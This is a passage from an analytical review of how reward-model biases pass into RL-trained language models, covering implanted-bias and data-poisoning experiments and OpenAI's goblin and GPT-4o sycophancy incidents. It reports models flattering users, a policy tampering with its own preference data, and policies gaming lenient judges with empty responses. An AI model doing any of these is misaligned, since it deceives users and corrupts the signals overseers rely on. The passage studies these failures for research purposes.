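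A common shortcut is to train one autoencoder and keep it fixed. *SAEPO* (2026) does this in a reinforcement learning method that uses the autoencoder to help decide which tokens deserve credit for a reward. With a fixed autoencoder, feature 500 refers to the same direction throughout training, so researchers can plot its activity over time, but the direction may not keep its meaning. If feature 500 represents headers and the policy starts to represent them along a slightly different direction, the feature will seem to fade even though the policy writes as many headers as before. If the policy develops a new feature, the autoencoder can only describe it as a mixture of old ones or leave it out.

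Measuring how well the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations is a partial check for this. Goodfire's autoencoder explained 86% of their variance on chat data and 83% on Dolci, which it had not seen in training. Those figures are for new texts in the same network. Comparing reconstruction before and after the network is trained would show whether the autoencoder's dictionary still covers the activations, although it could miss a small but important change.

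The alternative is to learn a shared dictionary of features from several networks at once. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) does this with a sparse crosscoder on three versions of a model: the base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each feature is scored by how specific it is to one version. Training on examples produced many features specific to that version, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed how strongly the model used existing ones. The pattern was the same for a Qwen model with four billion parameters and another with seven billion.

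If that holds generally, a fixed dictionary is a safer tool for following reinforcement learning than for following fine-tuning on examples. It would also be encouraging for forecasts, since forecasters can only predict the growth of features that exist before training. But all three networks in the comparison are language models that write text. A reward model scores text, and the same kind of comparison would have to include one to show how many features it shares with a policy.

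That difference in jobs makes features hard to match even with a perfect dictionary. A reward model reads a finished response, so its headers feature can become active after a header has appeared. The feature that makes a policy write a header has to be active beforehand. The policy probably also has a feature that responds to headers already on the page. Comparing activity token by token would match that feature to the reward model's much more closely, even though it might have little to do with whether the policy writes another header. Goodfire compares activity over whole responses, which makes differences in timing matter less but can't tell the two kinds of feature apart.

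Researchers could test whether a match has predictive value by fixing a list of matched features before training, then comparing their changes with those of unmatched policy features that have the same covariance with the reward. If both groups changed equally, the match would add no predictive information to the reward model's scores. If the matched features changed more, that would be the first direct evidence that a reward model's internals help predict what a policy learns better than the scores alone.

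Researchers would also need to be careful about the texts they use to build the dictionary. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for high-reward and low-reward reasoning. A small subset of its 16,384 features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. An ordinary autoencoder that had never seen the rewards scored only 0.01. However, the features may reflect whether a solution is finished rather than whether its reasoning is good. In the high-reward group, 99% of texts put their final answer in a box, compared with 69% in the low-reward group. Three simple signs of a finished solution (its length, a closed reasoning section and the box) were enough to tell the groups apart fairly well.

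## How much of an implanted bias reaches the policy?

When researchers find a bias in a finished reward model, they can't be sure what else the model learned along with it. If a policy later shows the same bias, the bias may have come from the reward model or from the policy's base model. An implanted bias is easier to trace because experimenters know what they added, can train a second policy without it, and can vary how much they add. Wang and colleagues used implanted biases this way to test predictions about formatting.

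Two other experiments from 2026 implanted a bias in a reward model and measured how much of it reached the policy. Their results seem contradictory, since only a trace of the bias reached the policy in one experiment, but it dominated nearly every response in the other. Both measured the bias from the reward model's scores, not its internals.

### A faint trace

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) wanted a way to check whether a company had trained a model on private documents it had promised not to use. They put a rare marker in some documents. When the marker was present, they gave slightly better feedback to answers that contained an odd pattern, such as a meaningless string of capitals. If the company trained on those documents, its reward model should learn to favour the pattern when the marker is present, and the policy should become a little more likely to write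 it.

On each of two datasets they trained 100 small policies, half of them with the documents and half without. The implant was in 1% of the examples. They measured the reward model's bias as

average of R(answer with pattern | marker) − R(same answer | no marker)

and the effect on the policy as

average of log p(pattern | marker) − log p(pattern | no marker)

On a question-answering dataset, the reward model's bias was 0.48 and the effect on the policy was about 0.08, or 17% of the bias. On meeting summaries, the bias was 0.53 and the effect was about 0.12, or 23%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases instead of amplifying them.

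The policies also differed from one another. The test detected 67% of the policies trained on the question-answering documents at a 10% false-positive rate, and the rest were hard to distinguish from policies trained without documents. The documents, implanted examples and random seeds all changed between runs, so even someone who knew the implanted bias would have had to predict a range of outcomes.

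### What the percentage measures

The two numbers are in different units. The first is a difference in score, and the second is a difference in the natural logarithm of a probability. A difference of 0.08 therefore means that the marker made the pattern about 8% more likely, and 0.12 means about 13%. An 8% increase would raise a habit found in 20% of responses to about 22%, but would barely change the frequency of a one-in-a-million string.

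A ratio between these units depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply every score and β by ten, the ratio falls from 17% to 1.7%, but the best policy stays the same because it depends only on r/β.

The percentage could also exceed 100%. Under the exponential tilt, a rare response that scores 0.48 above the alternatives would gain about 0.48/β in log-probability at the optimum. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.01 with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 0.04 with GRPO. Even at 0.04, the gain would be 12, which would make the response more than 100,000 times as likely. Rescaling rewards during training would change this figure, but 0.08 is so much smaller than 12 that the policies were probably far from the optimum.

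The KL penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the weak effect, although Chen and colleagues call their result consistent with that explanation. Their GRPO runs had four times the penalty of their PPO runs but a slightly larger average effect, though that difference may be due to chance.

The measure of reward-model bias could understate the policy's incentive, because it compares the same answer under two prompts, whereas training compares different answers to one prompt. The feedback rule accepts a decent ordinary answer with probability 0.6. If, when the marker is present, the implant raises this to 0.7 for an answer with the pattern and lowers it to 0.5 for one without, the two comparisons give different results. The reward model's loss trains its score towards the log-odds of acceptance, which are 0.85, 0.41 and 0 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The published measure should then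 be 0.85 minus 0.41, or about 0.44, which is close to the 0.48 and 0.53 observed. But the policy's incentive to write the pattern when the marker is present would be 0.85 minus 0, almost twice as large.

Readers can still use the percentage to compare runs with the same reward scale, penalty and training length, but it isn't a general estimate of how much of a bias survives reinforcement learning.

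### A takeover

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a policy that influences its own preference data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that it often wrote either a good answer full of the word "AI" or a bad answer without it, especially when the prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a preference pair.

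Only the preferred response contained the word "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it didn't favor the word itself. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. Shapira and colleagues prove a related result about agreement with users. If a reward model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, a statistic computed from pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response shows which kind gets the higher reward on average, but not whether people wanted the agreement or something that came with it.

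Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on their pairs and tested it on 1,000 matched pairs whose answers differed only in the keyword. The answer with "AI" scored higher in 76.9% of pairs, with an average lead of 0.61 points. They then trained the policy with PPO, and the share of its responses containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%.

A win rate measures how often one version scores higher, not by how much, so these figures don't show a bias growing from 77% to 100%. A reward model that always added 0.01 points for the keyword would have a win rate of 100% but create almost no incentive to use it.

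The ratio from *Behavioral Canaries* does no better here. The rise from 19.4% to 100% is an increase of 1.64 in log-probability. Dividing this by the lead of 0.61 gives about 270%, which looks like amplification. But among the policy's own responses, those with the keyword scored 8.5 points higher on average than those without it. Dividing by 8.5 instead gives 19%, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues describe as attenuation, even though the policy ended up showing the bias in every response.

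### Why the outcomes differed

The gap between 0.61 and 8.5 suggests the main reason. If the keyword is worth about as much in the policy's responses as in the matched pairs, it accounts for only 7% of those responses' advantage, and the rest came from their being better answers. Training pushed the policy towards good answers, and the policy had learned to put "AI" in them. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, removed the pattern before judging an answer's quality and kept the average rewards with and without the marker about equal.

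Hahm and colleagues tested how much quality mattered by building policies in which the keyword was less strongly linked to quality. They used best-of-N selection with up to 16 responses per prompt. When responses with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, the share containing the keyword rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, the share didn't rise.

Hahm and colleagues came closer to isolating the reward model's contribution by starting with two ordinary models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which the keyword had no such link with quality. They trained reward models on the biased pairs, then used them to train these policies with PPO. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model. These figures come from the checkpoints with the best answers, so the share may have been higher at other points. The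 biased reward models had a clear effect on ordinary policies, but a much smaller one than in the original takeover.

The starting frequency also differed greatly. The tampered policy already used "AI" in 19.4% of its responses, and in 42.4% when the prompt contained the phrase. Without an instruction, a model would almost never write a particular string of random capitals, so Chen and colleagues added one to the implanted training queries, telling the model to insert the pattern when it saw the marker. Going by their formulas, the test queries had no such instruction. A policy that had learned to follow the instruction better, without linking the pattern to the marker, would therefore show little effect on the test.

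The policy also had few chances to learn the pattern during training. With the implant in 1% of examples and a single pass through the data, a run on 10,000 prompts would include 100 with the marker. The effect was weaker at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%. Hahm and colleagues, by contrast, continued PPO until the keyword's share levelled off at 100%.

Their β was 0.001, a tenth of the PPO value in *Behavioral Canaries* and a fortieth of the GRPO value. The smaller β let the policy move further, but it is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since the penalty probably didn't cause the weak effect. Neither study varied β by itself, and the two used models of different sizes and reward models with different score scales, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed.

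### When a clean test points the wrong way

Using a reward model that never saw the biased data does not necessarily prevent the bias from growing. Hahm and colleagues used four such models to choose among the tampered policy's responses, and the keyword "AI" became more common as the number of candidates grew, even though all four models preferred the version without it in matched pairs.

The table shows how much the keyword changes the score on average in matched pairs, and how much the policy's own responses with the keyword outscore those without it on average. Each reward model has its own scale, so only the signs can be compared between rows. The first four reward models were trained on the biased pairs. InfoRM, WARM and RRM are published designs intended to resist misleading cues.

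| Reward model | Keyword version wins | Effect in matched pairs | Lead in policy's responses | Keyword share under PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.9% | +0.61 | +8.48 | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | +0.60 | +5.24 | up to 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | +0.64 | +4.74 | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | +0.27 | +5.08 | up to 67% |
| Skywork | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 | not tested |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 | not tested |
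| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 | not tested |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 | not tested |

This reverses the earlier case of headers in padded answers. A matched pair holds quality fixed, but the policy's own responses don't. URM takes off 1.57 points for the keyword, and the answers containing it are so much better that they still lead by 6.54. With the keyword in 19.4% of responses, p(1 − p) is about 0.156. Multiplying this by −1.57 gives −0.25, a forecast of fewer keywords. Multiplying it by 6.54 gives a covariance of +1.02, a forecast of more. (The second figure pools responses to different prompts, so it may be inflated, but best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and the keyword's share rose there too.)

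The matched-pair result could still matter later in training. Under one of the outside models, the highest-scoring response would presumably be a good answer without the keyword. A policy trained for long enough might learn to write such answers, making the keyword less common again. But Hahm and colleagues had taught their policy to write badly whenever it left the keyword out, so it would have few good examples without the keyword to learn from. They used the outside models only for best-of-N, so it is unknown whether PPO would eventually remove the keyword.

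For the four reward models trained on the biased pairs, both measures correctly predict that PPO makes the keyword more common, but neither explains by how much. The keyword's win rate in matched pairs was higher under InfoRM than under the standard model, yet the keyword appeared in only 59% of the responses from the policy trained against InfoRM. Dividing the keyword's score lead in each policy's responses by the spread of that reward model's scores gives between 2.1 and 2.3 for all four, so the adjusted lead doesn't explain the difference either. Answers also improved less under InfoRM and RRM, which suggests that those policies may have learned less overall.

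A similar failure occurred without anyone linking a feature to quality on purpose. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained a reward model on preference data from which they had removed every example with a list. In matched pairs, it scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time, which is almost exactly neutral. They used its scores to pick the best and worst of five responses from a Llama policy, then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The policy still used more lists after training. They don't report why, but responses with lists may have had other properties that the reward model scored highly.

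A feature can also change when only the reward for another feature has been altered, as with the closing summaries in the earlier example. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted up to eight points per 100 tokens from a Skywork reward model's scores, so the size of the implanted bias is known exactly. After 600 steps of GRPO, the policy wrote shorter answers, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Confidence and trivia accuracy did not change when the policy was trained without the penalty.

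A matched-pair test of confidence couldn't have revealed this, because the penalty doesn't change the difference in score between two equally long answers. The covariance predictor might have revealed it, because expressing doubt takes words. If the starting policy's more confident answers were also shorter, a length penalty would favour confidence. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They recommend testing with responses from at least two policies, after best-of-N or training, and tracking several features at once.

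That advice still requires someone to choose the features. Hahm and colleagues tried to find the problem with a method that doesn't rely on knowing the keyword. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 responses and checked whether Qwen2.5-7B's activations separated the responses into two groups with different rewards. The method flagged 50 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which they had used as the trigger, but more than half of the flagged prompts were false alarms. The method uses a language model's activations and the reward model's scores, so it isn't evidence about the reward model's internals.

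### Other doses and responses

Zhang and colleagues also tested how a reward model responds to different small shares of biased training pairs, in which only the preferred response had bold text or a list. They measured how often the model scored the formatted version higher in matched pairs.

| Added pairs | Wins for bold | Wins for lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
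| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The increase in bias was far from proportional to the share of biased pairs. For lists, the smallest share produced most of the increase, while for bold text the largest jump came between 0.35% and 0.70%. The share alone would have made the reward model's bias hard to predict, and the policy's even harder.

The training method affected how much of the bias reached the policy. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards both kinds of formatting and gave each method the same number of reward scores. Policies trained with PPO, or with repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses, picked up more formatting than a policy trained with one round of DPO. The policy trained with repeated DPO already used as much formatting as the single-round policy after the first of its three rounds, with a third of the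 data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy finding new ways to exploit the bias as it keeps generating new responses.

Some implanted biases have been measured only in the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports one such case, in which a stock opening phrase appeared in 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones.

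In that 2026 study, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points on its own test set after training on the altered data. The phrase appears only in the preferred response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. If the phrase were the only feature used to predict preferences, a Bradley-Terry model would assign it a reward of log(0.64/0.04), or about 2.8 points.

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters part of the preference data, relates the data directly to the policy's behaviour. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that, within the range tested, each equal increase in the share of altered data multiplied the frequency of an implanted behaviour by about the same factor. The factor differed between models and behaviours, so the effect of a given share on one model would not predict its effect on another.

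Experiments can also test bias transfer by removing a bias from the reward model instead of implanting one. *BiasReducer* (2026) edited a Mistral-7B reward model to reduce its biases, then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B policies with GRPO against the original and edited versions. The policies trained against the edited version were less verbose and less sycophantic, and maintained response quality. Only the reward model differed in this comparison, so the result is good evidence that some of the policies' bias came from it.

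All of these are controlled experiments on fairly small models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in theory how a temporary shift in annotators' judgement could pass through a reward model into a policy, with a stronger effect when the KL penalty is smaller. It notes that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in a real RLHF system.

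## Has inspecting a reward explained a habit in a deployed model?

A company that notices an odd habit in a released model has to search for the cause, usually among many rewards, datasets and instructions, whereas experimenters who implant a bias already know its source. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases. In the first, it compared scores and found a reward that favoured the habit. In the second, it attributed the habit to a change in the mix of rewards but published no scores.

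### Goblins in ChatGPT

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

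After GPT-5.4 there was a bigger increase, which OpenAI found was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explain part of this, since any model told to be playful might mention goblins, but they don't easily explain the growth. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Unless the instructions also changed, training probably caused the increase.

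OpenAI suspected the stage that trains models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for other outputs on the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with those words higher, showing what OpenAI calls positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

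### What the 76.2% measures

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets with positive uplift, not the share of individual comparisons that the output with a goblin won. Presumably a dataset had positive uplift if outputs with creature words scored higher on average than outputs without them. Suppose the goblin output loses 60 comparisons in a dataset by 0.1 points each and wins 40 by 0.5 points each. Its average lead is 0.14 points, so the dataset would count as positive even though the goblin output lost most of the comparisons. OpenAI doesn't report the share of comparisons won, which could be well above or below 76.2%.

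It doesn't report the number of datasets either. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, in which case 16 had positive uplift. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would come out positive about 1.3% of the time. That would be weak evidence against luck if OpenAI had picked the most extreme of dozens of rewards. But the usage figures had pointed to the Nerdy personality before anyone compared the rewards, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

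OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without creatures, but it doesn't say that anyone matched them in other respects. The Deep Feed (2026) and a forum essay, *The goblins are the paperclips*, misread this comparison when they describe the outputs without creatures as "equivalent". An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was meant to favour playfulness. The goblin itself may have added nothing to the reward. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the word "AI" added nothing by itself, but the policy had learned to put it in its better answers.

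One could find out by replacing each goblin with some other playful image and scoring the answers again. The result would matter for a repair. If the reward favours playful images in general, a team that filtered out goblins might get a different animal. There are signs of this in the data that OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, where it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

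For forecasting, though, unmatched answers to the same task are the right comparison, and the covariance rule would have predicted more goblins under the Nerdy instructions in most of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the average gap in score or the share of outputs with goblins, so outsiders can't calculate how large an increase to expect. The outputs also came from training that was already under way, and a sample from the model before training might have contained too few goblins for a comparison.

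Someone inspecting the reward would also have had to think of checking for goblins. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this habit only because it was a single noun that anyone could search for, and that most side effects of a reward, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools, would be harder to spot. The essay also says that such side effects are probably much more common than the episodes people notice, which is plausible, but it gives no count. An automated search for unknown biases might have listed creature words as candidates, but OpenAI doesn't mention running one.

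All of this evidence comes from scores. OpenAI reports nothing about the internals of the network that produced them, and it doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a reward model trained on preferences or from a language model following written grading instructions.

### Responses that the reward never scored

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, so the reward's scores were no basis for predicting a change in ordinary responses. But OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose over training by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. It concludes that the habit transferred to ordinary responses.

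If training made a single adjustment to the network that multiplied the odds of a creature word everywhere, one would expect creature words to increase by the same proportion in Nerdy responses and in others. For example, if goblins appeared in 1 in 100 Nerdy responses and 1 in 10,000 others, tripling both rates would give 3 in 100 and 3 in 10,000, and Nerdy users would notice long before anyone else.

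The released models didn't follow this pattern. According to PC Gamer's figures, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The two models differ in more than one stage of training, so these figures need not match the curves from a single stage. Still, the habit seems to have spread furthest to personalities that resemble Nerdy, and other training or instructions seem to have held it back elsewhere. The Nerdy reward's scores would not have revealed which personalities would show the largest increases.

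The habit could also spread from one model to the next. Developers often fine-tune a new model on responses that an earlier one wrote. If reinforcement learning has made goblins more common in those responses, the new model can learn the habit by imitating them, even without a reward for goblins at that stage. OpenAI calls this a feedback loop and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

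The exponential tilt shows how such a loop could amplify a habit. In the earlier example with headers, one unit of extra reward at β = 1 raised a feature from 0.1% of responses to 0.27%. If the next model starts at 0.27% because it has copied those responses, the same reward raises the share to 0.73%, and a third round raises it to about 2%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how far each model moves from its own starting point, which already has more of the habit each round. Real fine-tuning wouldn't copy the share exactly, and developers change their rewards between models, so the growth could be faster or slower. But a forecast for one round would miss the accumulation even if it was right about that round.

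GPT-5.5 seems to be an example. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have been trained both on the reused responses and with the Nerdy reward. The increase can't show how much each contributed.

Goblin mentions under GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but the drop is weaker evidence about the reward than it looks. Retiring a personality changes the model's instructions, not the model. If Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and two-thirds of goblin mentions, and its users switched to the other personalities and got goblins at their average rate, mentions would fall by about 66% whatever had caused the habit.

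### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

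The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

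This explanation is consistent with the covariance rule. When training uses a weighted sum of rewards, a feature's covariance with the total reward is the same weighted sum of its covariances with each reward. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.10 with the primary reward and +0.15 with the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, flattery's covariance with the total is −0.025, so flattery should decline. At 50%, the covariance is +0.025 and flattery should grow. The sign changes at 40%. Someone who inspected each reward separately and described both correctly could still predict the wrong direction if they didn't know the weights.

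These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published no scores or weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It's also unclear how new the thumbs data was. In its first account, OpenAI described such ratings as part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it said the update introduced the additional reward. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

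According to OpenAI, its standard tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

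The user trial was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in such a trial even if it has only become more flattering. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the trial partly measured the proxy reward again when OpenAI needed to measure the gold reward.

### Could someone have read it in the reward model?

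OpenAI researchers later built a tool that might have helped. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics, lists of grading criteria in plain English. A second language model uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses, and the rubric is rated higher the more closely those judgements match the reward model's preference probabilities. This tool, too, uses only the reward model's scores.

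Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first model's rubrics rewarded accepting the user's premise, affirming their feelings, sounding confident and giving concrete answers, even with minor inaccuracies. The second model's rubrics put more weight on accuracy and discouraged excessive validation. They describe the first model's bias as mild sycophancy and warn that optimising for it could repeat what happened with GPT-4o.

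They published this almost a year after the rollback, when everyone at OpenAI knew to look for sycophancy, and they don't say that either reward model had a role in training GPT-4o. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, which could account for some of the contrast. The rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model agreed with it on about 76% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That figure is for a whole rubric, so it doesn't confirm any single line in it. In tests by He and colleagues, most plausible explanations of a score failed when someone edited the responses, so there is reason to check the line about accepting premises separately.

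### The training runs that are missing

Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports retraining the model without the suspect reward and with everything else unchanged, which would establish the cause. For the goblins, OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model mentions goblins less, it won't be clear which change was responsible. Separating their effects would take four training runs from one checkpoint, with and without the reward, each on filtered and unfiltered data. Counting goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy instructions in each run would also show how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from reused responses. OpenAI gives no results from any model trained after the changes. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it relied on an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's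 goblin obsession may be hilarious* notes that this was a workaround.

The GPT-4o rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't replace such an experiment. But OpenAI may have had some of the models it needed. It says it usually tests adjustments to training independently before combining them, and that each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. If it kept those versions, it could have run its new sycophancy tests on them. If the version that added only the thumbs reward was sycophantic, that would suggest the reward was a cause. If none of the separate versions was sycophantic, the cause would be the combination, as OpenAI suspects.

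## Why can a correct reading of the reward model still give a wrong forecast?

In both cases, OpenAI worked backwards from a habit to a reward that might have caused it. A forecaster has to predict the habit from the reward model, and can get it wrong even with an accurate description of that model, because what a policy learns also depends on what it writes at the start of training, how developers repair the flaws they find, and what the policy writes later in training.

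### One reward, different policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure the gap between the two scores. A reward model that scores the better response 0.01 points higher is as accurate as one that scores it 5 points higher, but the second pushes the policy much harder toward the better response.

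Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the gaps with the reward variance, the variance of the score over a policy's responses to one prompt:

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))²]

Here y₁ and y₂ are two independent responses from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score, and the reward model's accuracy doesn't affect it. The proof starts from the known result that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, is nearly zero when the variance is low. They also show that the higher derivatives are nearly zero, so the gradient can't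 grow quickly.

Under the covariance rule, a small spread in scores limits how much training can change a habit, because the covariance of a feature with the reward can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If the number of headers has a standard deviation of 5 and the scores have one of 0.02, the covariance is at most 0.1, however much the reward model favours headers in another policy's responses. GRPO divides by the spread of scores for each prompt, which magnifies both small gaps and noise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that when responses are of similar quality, GRPO may reinforce some of them at random.

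To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures. All scores are on a common scale.

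| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in true quality. The compressed reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. One imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores for the first couple of passes, but the advantage didn't last, because true quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall. Accuracy correlated negatively with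 improvement, partly because the very small set of reward models included the deliberately compressed one, so this isn't evidence that accuracy does harm.

The variance in reward depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent response a high score and every other response the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the excellent response can learn from it quickly, but a policy that almost never does gets the same low score for nearly all its responses, so it has little to learn from. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, and the reward model that improved quality most differed from one policy to another. The least accurate of the four on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own score the most, without a matching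 gain in quality.

These experiments measured reward rather than which behaviors the policy learned, so they are mainly evidence about how fast a policy will change. A list of what the reward model values leaves out the variance in reward, which a forecast based on the policy's own responses already takes into account.

### Which flaw a policy finds

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether one can predict a specific bad habit. They trained a small Qwen policy on maths problems with GRPO, using language models as judges rather than reward models that give a score. The judges sometimes accept a response that contains no solution. For 14 kinds of empty response, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted it and how often the policy wrote it. They multiplied the two rates and recorded the result before training.

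In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy began to exploit one of these flaws. The product correctly predicted which flaw it would exploit first in all 12 runs, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only 6. Someone who knew exactly how often the judge accepted each flaw would therefore have picked the wrong one in half of these runs. The acceptance rate was more useful for predicting whether the policy would exploit a given flaw at all, which is an easier question. It scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.974 for the product.

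A refined version of the measure is

p(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where p is how often the policy writes a given kind of empty response, a is how often the judge accepts that kind, and q is how often it accepts the policy's responses overall. The numerator is the covariance between writing such a response and having it accepted, since p·a is the probability of both together. The denominator is the standard deviation of acceptance. Apart from pooling all the prompts, this is the covariance predictor adjusted for GRPO, although Lyu and colleagues derived it from the expected advantage. It scored 0.993, which is some independent support for the rule that Wang and colleagues tested on formatting.

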